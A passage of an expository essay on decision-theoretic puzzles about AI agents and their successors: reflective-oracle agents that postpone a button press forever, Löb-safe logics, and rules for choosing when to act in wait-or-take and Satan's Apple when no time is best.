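This freedom prevents contradictions. Take a program that asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is above 0.5, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would answer 0 and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, in which case the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions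 for all such programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with expected utilities u₀ and u₁, both between 0 and 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers 1 if the second action is better and 0 if the first is. If they tie, either answer is allowed. When finitely many agents that use the same oracle interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning none could do better by changing only its own choice. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle.

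### Taylor's analysis of the button

Jessica Taylor applied these agents to the button problem. Let b_i be the oracle's reported probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth b_{i+1}, so agent i must press if b_{i+1} is below 1 and may do anything if it equals 1.

A program that looked through the agents one by one for a press would never halt if nobody pressed, so the oracle's guarantee wouldn't apply to it. Taylor instead defined a program for each b_i that checks agent i and then uses the oracle to sample from the program for b_{i+1}. This gives

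$$b_i=1-(1-a_i)(1-b_{i+1})$$

Suppose some b_i were below 1. Then b_{i+1} would also be below 1, so agent i would be certain to press, and b_i would be 1 after all. Every b_i is therefore 1. But if every b_i is 1, the equation holds for any values of a_i, and no agent has to press:

| Probability that agent i presses | Reported probability of a press | Actual probability that anyone ever presses |
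|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/(i+2) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/(i+2)² | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the oracle reports that a press is certain, although no agent ever presses. Each report is consistent with the next, just as a value of 5 in every cycle solves the Bellman equation for wait-or-take. Any agent would gain by pressing, so the pattern isn't a Nash equilibrium, but it can still occur because the equilibrium theorem covers only finitely many agents.

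With a last agent, the problem disappears, just as it does for agents that rely on proofs.

Discounting also makes the agents press. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by γ < 1, waiting is worth at most γ, because no reported value can exceed 1. Pressing is worth 1, so every agent presses when its turn comes, starting with agent 0. The agents also can't keep waiting on a false promise, because the reported value would have to grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a reported value of 0.5 would exceed 1 after 69 steps.

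A deadline has a weaker effect. If only a press by step 1,000 counts, the agent at step 1,000 gains nothing by waiting, so it presses, but earlier agents may press or wait. Both goals are continuous in the sense Wyeth and Hutter use, because a long enough beginning of the history nearly determines the utility. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to such goals, and Taylor thought one could probably prove that reflective-oracle agents then act optimally. She was less sure that people would want a continuous goal.

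Under discounting, these agents fully trust their successors, since the oracle gives the exact probability of each successor's actions. Such an oracle is hard to obtain. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on the fact that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approach their answers through endless revision. The paper concedes that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. In the undiscounted button problem, even agents that share an oracle press the button under some reflective oracles and wait forever under others.

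### Is it just a missing base case?

A common reply is that the paradox is only a recursion without a base case. If every chain of successors must end, some agent will press the button. The chain might end because the universe is finite, or because the first agent builds in a counter that falls with each handover and forces a press at zero.

This diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem. The agents reach the faulty conclusion because they assume that whatever their successors prove is true, the same assumption that lets them hand over work. With a counter, an agent can check directly that its successors will press the button, because it can predict their behaviour from a simple rule. Such predictions are of little use when a successor has to find a solution that the agent can't foresee.

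An argument for trust can also lack a base case without an endless chain. In the discussion of *Vingean Reflection*, one objection to letting an agent imitate its copies was that a perfect predictor could tell the agent it is about to perform some action. The agent would reason that it performs only actions it has proved safe, conclude that this one must be safe, and perform it. The prediction would come true for any action, although nobody would have checked that the action was safe. The summary therefore requires the copy to have made the decision on its own.

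### Successors that can fail

Real successors are not perfectly reliable. Suppose each handover fails with probability q, and after a failure nobody can ever press. Pressing now is worth 1, while leaving it to the next agent is worth at most 1−q. The two can be equal only if q is zero, so with any q above zero the agent presses now. With q = 0.001, a plan to press after one handover is worth 0.999, and a plan to press after 1,000 is worth about 0.37.

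This works even for agents that use Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's unsound theories, provided they compare expected utilities. These theories can prove that waiting is worth at most 1−q and, because they are consistent, can't also prove that it is worth 1. The agents press, although they still believe ZFC is inconsistent. Reflective-oracle agents also press, because the reported probability of a later press is below 1.

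The failure breaks the tie between pressing and waiting only if it is permanent. If each successor forgets to press with probability q < 1 but the next one can try again, the probability that n successors in a row forget is qⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Waiting is then as good as pressing.

Random errors in the agents' own choices can also help prevent endless deferral. Suppose each agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^{αU}, where U is the action's expected utility and α is a positive number. Since pressing is never worse than waiting, each agent presses with a probability of at least 1/2. Someone therefore presses within two steps on average, even if every agent thinks waiting would be just as good.

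In the button problem, a small risk that a handover will fail is enough to stop endless deferral, because delay brings no benefit. If each successor could instead do the job 2% better and handovers failed 1% of the time, each delay would multiply the expected value by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. The agent would then defer forever, as it does when rewards grow faster than the discount reduces them.

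### Should infinite problems count?

Some people doubt that the paradox needs repair. Many ways of reasoning break down in infinite problems, and real agents may never have endlessly many successors, so it might be unreasonable to demand correct answers there. One response is that people see at once that the first agent should press, so a formal system that doesn't reach this conclusion lacks part of how people reason. The same gap might matter in a finite problem. One example is the false belief about ZFC that comes with the unsound theories.

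Taylor responded by asking whether people would value a wonderful civilization that lasted long enough and then died almost as much as one that lasted indefinitely. For someone who answers no, a continuous utility function leaves out something important, and the future can't be cut off at a distant date.

The example shows that continuity may be too strict a requirement, but not that anyone needs a goal like the one in the button problem. Suppose that utility is 1 if the civilization lasts forever and 0 if it ever ends. This goal isn't continuous, yet it doesn't reward deferral. Policies that keep the civilization alive for 100 years, 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on all score 0, while a policy that they approach in the limit keeps it alive forever and scores 1. The utility jumps up at the limit, whereas in the button problem it drops from 1 to 0. Survival is also a claim that something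 never happens, which agents with Fallenstein's theories can trust their successors to prove. The difficulty returns if the civilization must also achieve something at an unspecified date, such as settling another star system, and the date doesn't affect the utility.

### Weaker belief in Löb-safe logics

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives up positive introspection, the principle that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Löb's proof uses the corresponding step for provability, from "S proves L" to "S proves that S proves L", so without positive introspection his theorem no longer follows for belief.

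The paper instead puts a mild condition on belief. In its main logic, an agent can't believe a statement while also believing that it doesn't know the statement. A weaker version forbids belief only when the agent knows that it doesn't know the statement. The paper rejects a stronger condition, that the agent believes all its beliefs are knowledge, because Löb's theorem would then apply again.

The agent can regard each of its beliefs as possibly knowledge, but it has no general principle that whatever it believes is true. The paper doesn't discuss successors or the button. If an agent took the same attitude to its successor's beliefs, and the successor believed the button would be pressed later, the agent could conclude only that a later press was possible. That isn't enough to justify waiting, so the agent would press the button now. It would also have no general reason to rely on a successor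 for anything important.

The logics' treatment of knowledge also fails, but for a different reason. It appears to provide full trust, because the agent knows that whatever it knows is true. This principle leads to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "I don't know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, so the sentence is true. The logic has now proved the sentence, and one of its rules is that agents know everything the logic proves, so the agent does know it. Logicians call this contradiction the knower paradox, and it arises even without positive introspection. Since the paper's agents are meant to reason about self-referential sentences, the logics would have to give up another principle as well.

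### Chains that no program can list

Another way to keep strong trust is to use a chain of theories that no program can list. The negative result about Σ₂ statements doesn't cover such chains. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) shows that whether one exists depends on how each theory refers to the next.

Suppose that each theory proves that it has a successor, and identifies that successor by the number of a program that lists its axioms. Then even a limit-computable list of such theories is impossible. A chain exists if the formula that picks out the successor can have the more complex form "for all x, there is a y". If each theory instead describes its successor axiom by axiom, a simpler formula is enough. A program can eventually reject any statement that isn't one of the successor's axioms, but it can't always confirm one that is.

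These chains don't let agents safely leave the button to their successors. When no program can list the theories, "some agent presses" is no longer a Σ₂ statement as it stands, because saying what a theory fails to prove now requires an extra existential quantifier. The statement is therefore not among those on which each theory trusts the next, so the usual argument for waiting fails.

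## Choosing when to act if no time is best: commitment, near-optimal and random rules, 2004 to 2026

Sound proofs and accurate predictions can get the button pressed, but they don't help an agent in wait-or-take, where acting at any time is worse than acting one cycle later. Philosophers have asked what a rational person should do in this position since at least 1983, when John Pollock described EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints Pollock's question of when to drink it. The wine would always be better later, but someone who keeps waiting for that reason never drinks any.

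The same puzzle can arise without waiting. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets you live for any finite time you name. If a longer life is always better, no choice is best. When there is a limit to how good a life can be, they suggest picking a number large enough to come close to it. If the value of a life grows in proportion to its length, there is no limit to approach. In that case they stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices, so asking for two years is better than asking for one.

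### Satan's Apple

In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into an hour. God will expel her from the Garden if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1−1/2ⁿ, which rises towards 1, but taking all of them is worth −9, so the value drops at the limit, as it does in wait-or-take.

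Satan points out that the first piece adds 1/2 whatever else Eve does. Taking it carries no penalty if she takes finitely many others, and if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her anyway. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all.

Suppose first that Eve decides about all the pieces at once. Satan's argument then relies on a step that works only in finite problems. If there are finitely many combinations, one is best, and it must include every piece that improves any combination it is added to. Eve has no best combination, so she has no reason to take every such piece.

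When Eve decides piece by piece, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she thinks each choice will affect later ones. If she can bind herself, she should commit to a plan such as taking the first million pieces and no more, although no such plan is best. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it.

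But suppose she can't bind herself and is sure that no choice affects any later one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece will still make her better off.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so should recommend taking piece 37. The advice is disastrous overall, but no adviser has made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice is rational, because people only face individual choices. In their view, Eve's problem is that she can't bind herself, which is not a failure of rationality.

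### Why wait-or-take is different

This defence doesn't apply directly to wait-or-take. Eve does better by taking each piece, whatever she expects to do later, but waiting is better only if the agent eventually takes the reward. An agent that correctly expects to keep waiting forever should take the reward now. So if an agent waits in every cycle, each choice to wait makes sense only if the agent is wrong about its later choices.

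Arntzenius and colleagues find a similar mistake in a puzzle that resembles Hutter's work-and-holiday environment. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each time he leaves Hell, God offers him the same deal again, and he accepts, so he never reaches Heaven. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

Better foresight doesn't solve wait-or-take either, because the problem has no stable pattern of choices. Bacon (2011) describes puzzles like this, including one with a rule like that of Yablo's paradox. The agent can respond rationally to any single choice in the sequence, but not to all of them. So in wait-or-take, an agent with accurate beliefs about its own future must make a mistake somewhere, whereas in Satan's Apple it can be right about everything and still end up outside the Garden.

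Arntzenius and colleagues also discuss a case close to the variant in which the reward is always exactly 1. Fred must answer "0" or "1" over and over, forever, and wins a prize if he answers "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and always answers "0". They think Fred was irrational only if he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start to answer "1" but failed to form it.

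### Is the inability to commit an excuse?

Meacham rejects the general principle behind this defence, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and a theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure in the original one. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody would excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

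The excuse isn't reasonable, because Meacham shows that some decision theories avoid disaster without binding. One of them, cohesive decision theory, uses the agent's initial beliefs and preferences to find the best complete strategy, and the agent then takes the action that strategy prescribes for its current situation. The agent therefore acts as it would have bound itself to act, even if it has no way to bind itself.

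When no option is best, Meacham permits any option within 1/10ⁿ of the supremum, for some large n, or any option worth at least 10ⁿ if there is no upper limit. If we apply this tolerance to strategies in wait-or-take, with n = 3, the acceptable strategies are those that take the reward in cycle 1,000 or later. But in every cycle, waiting is part of some acceptable strategy that takes the reward later. An agent could therefore perform an acceptable action in every cycle and never take the reward.

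Meacham notes a corresponding limit in Satan's Apple, where cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Meacham cites stricter theories of planning from Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, which under certain conditions require an agent to stop at the point it has settled on.

### Casper's variants

Stephen Casper argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) that even a superintelligent system might have lasting flaws that rarely matter but cause obviously bad decisions in unusual situations. Casper has also described several versions of the postponement dilemma, in which an agent without discounting always chooses the action that leaves the highest expected utility available. The rewards and costs in the third row are illustrative.

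| Variant | Expected value of stopping after t steps | Result of never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of t at time t | t | 0 |
| A reward of 1−1/2ᵗ at time t | 1−1/2ᵗ | 0 |
| A reward of 2t at time t, but each wait costs 1 | t | A loss that grows without limit |
| A coin that triples the stake on heads and wipes it out on tails | 1.5ᵗ | 0, with probability 1 |

In the third variant, the agent's losses grow along with the total it could finish with. After 1,000 waits it has lost 1,000, but it could press the button and finish 1,000 ahead. A penalty for each wait does produce a best time to act if the reward is bounded. If the penalty in wait-or-take were 0.001 per wait, the agent would take the reward in cycle 32, because waiting once more would raise the reward by only 1/1,056.

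The coin game starts with a stake of 1. Each flip has an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it, so flipping again always raises the expected stake by half. After ten flips the expected stake is about 57.7, but the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 and otherwise has nothing. An agent that always flips again eventually loses everything, on average after two flips, rather than waiting forever.

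Casper also reduces the dilemma to a single question from an all-powerful being, who offers the agent as much utility as the number the agent names. An agent that keeps searching for a larger number never answers.

### Committing to a time that is good enough

If the possible rewards have a finite supremum, the agent can choose a tolerance ε and commit to acting once it can get within ε of the supremum. In wait-or-take, it can take the reward in any cycle k ≥ 1/ε, such as cycle 100 for a tolerance of 0.01. In the second of Casper's variants, the agent needs only 7 steps for the same tolerance, because the shortfall halves at each step.

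The agent does have to keep to the rule. In cycle 100, waiting one more cycle would still add about 0.0001, so an agent that reconsiders has the same kind of reason to wait as it had in cycle 99. An artificial agent can keep to the rule without willpower or an outside constraint, because a designer can build in the instruction to take any reward of at least 1−ε. The agent then applies the same test in every cycle and has no earlier plan to abandon.

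A smaller ε always yields a higher reward. Halving it from 0.01 to 0.005, for example, delays the action from cycle 100 to cycle 200 and gains 0.005. An agent that tried to choose ε by maximizing its reward would need the smallest positive number, which doesn't exist, so it would face the original problem again. A designer may have a good reason to prefer cycle 100, such as the cost of running the agent for longer. But if that cost matters, it belongs in the agent's goal, and the problem may then have a best time.

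### Stopping at random

Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that even a slightly imperfect commitment would ruin Eve. Suppose she resolves to refuse all further pieces but has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of taking each one anyway. With probability 1, she then takes infinitely many pieces.

The same lapses would help in wait-or-take. An agent that always intends to wait, but has a 1 in 10 million chance of taking the reward by accident in each cycle, will eventually take it with probability 1. Its expected reward is about 0.999998. Its reason for waiting is also now correct, because it will take the reward later.

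A designer could build in such lapses deliberately. If the agent takes with a fixed probability p in each cycle, starting from cycle 1, its expected reward is

$$1-\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac1p$$

An agent that takes the reward with probability p in each cycle earns about 0.953 on average for p = 0.01 and 0.993 for p = 0.001. It needs no memory or clock. With p = 0.01 it takes the reward in cycle 100 on average, but it would earn more, 0.99, by always taking it in cycle 100. A smaller p is always better, except that an agent with p = 0 never takes the reward and earns nothing.

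Random stopping can achieve more when rewards have no upper limit. In the variant with a reward of t at time t, every fixed date gives a finite reward. Casper's example gives an infinite expected reward, although the agent is certain to stop. Let the agent toss a fair coin at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and press the button at the first heads. It presses at time 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its expected reward is

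$$\frac12\cdot2+\frac14\cdot4+\frac18\cdot8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots=\infty$$

The chance that the agent is still waiting after n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the same sum for a game in which a player wins 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n. The infinite expectation comes from rare, enormous rewards. Half the time the agent gets only 2, and its chance of getting at least 1,024 is 1 in 512. Since the reward equals the time waited, the expected wait is also infinite.

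| Rule when the reward at time t is t | Expected reward | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Press at time 100 | 100 | Press at time 101 |
| Press with probability 1% at each step | 100 | Press with probability 0.5%, which gives 200 |
| Toss a coin at times 2, 4, 8, … and press at the first heads | Infinite | Toss in the same way, then wait one more step before pressing |

The improved coin rule in the last row earns exactly 1 more than the other coin rule however the coin lands. But both have infinite expected reward, so comparing expectations can't rank them. That requires a further principle, such as preferring a rule that does better in every case, much as the overtaking criterion can rank policies whose totals are both infinite. By that principle, waiting two more steps is better again, and no distribution of stopping times is best.

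Tossing a coin doesn't remove the need for commitment either. Suppose the first heads comes at time 8. Pressing now is worth 8, while ignoring the result and continuing to toss has an infinite expected reward. An agent that reconsiders each time the coin lands heads will therefore ignore every heads.

The coin game shows that an infinite expectation may be worth little. If the agent commits in advance to a random number of flips, choosing n flips with probability ½(2/3)ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each n contributes ½ to the expected stake, so the total is infinite. But the agent leaves with nothing three times out of four. Casper answers this kind of complaint by saying that one can always adjust the distribution, and that anyone who still dislikes the result is really objecting to unbounded utility.

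### Which assumption is at fault?

Some theorists conclude that utility must have an upper limit. *Trust in Bayes* discusses Vann McGee's argument that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose utility is unbounded. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, a gambler can accept or refuse each of an infinite series of bets on when a coin first lands tails. Every bet has a positive expected value, and the first n bets together are worth 2−1/2ⁿ dollars, but a gambler who accepts them all loses one dollar whatever happens.

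Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to forbid unbounded utility, because some preferences that require it look coherent. They imagine a man called Methuselah who would turn down a guaranteed dollar for any chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. They also divide each of the bets among many people, so that each person risks only one dollar. Everyone then has a favourable bet even if their utility is bounded, but the group still loses a dollar. They conclude that the trouble comes from adding up infinitely many expectations and has little to do with unbounded utility.

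A limit on utility would remove some of Casper's variants but not others. Suppose an amount x is worth x/(x+1), which is always less than 1. In the coin game, the opening stake is then worth 1/2, while one flip gives an even chance of 3/4, worth 3/8. More flips can't raise that to 1/2, because after the first flip the agent has at least an even chance of ending with nothing and can never get as much as 1, so it keeps its stake. But the limit doesn't remove the variant with rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on, because these become 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which are the payoffs in wait-or-take.

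In *Against Optimality*, Pollock blamed optimization itself and thought that it fails even in everyday planning. Suppose an office robot has to deliver one copy of a document, and office 1 is a slightly better destination than office 2. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just delivering to office 1, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Adding a useful, unrelated step to a rival plan nearly always produces a better plan than the original, so almost no plan of limited scope is optimal. This problem differs from wait-or-take because a robot with finitely many possible plans for its whole life would have a best one, although it might never be able to find it.

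Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, proposed treating decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target. That suits an agent that has to act before it has finished thinking, but the agent could still postpone forever in wait-or-take. If it plans to take the reward in cycle 100, finds in cycle 50 that cycle 200 would be better, and keeps revising its plan like this, it never takes the reward.

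In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) defends expected value theory in a related dispute. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the future may support probabilities for which the ordinary theory can't rank any options, and that a strong enough extension can still evaluate those options. Such an extension might also rank the two coin rules above, but it wouldn't supply a best rule, because a more complete ranking can still have no highest-ranked option.

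Wait-or-take is evidence against blaming unbounded utility or expected values, because its rewards never exceed 1 and nothing in it is random. The third possibility is to drop only the demand for a maximum, as Meacham's tolerance and the ranking by Arntzenius and colleagues do. When there is no best option, the usual objection to settling for a good enough one, that it is less than the best, applies equally to every option and so gives no reason to reject any particular one.

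If it is irrational to choose an option when a better one is available, every choice in wait-or-take is irrational, including never taking. In *God Meets Satan's Apple*, Rubio extends problems of this kind to a perfect creator deciding which world to make. Rubio concludes from weak assumptions about rationality and morality that no world is possible, and sees only one way to avoid this conclusion: accepting that no moral or rational limits apply to what God can create.

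An agent in wait-or-take can still rank its options if none has to be the best. But every date has a better alternative, so the agent or its designer has to choose one that the ranking can't fully justify.
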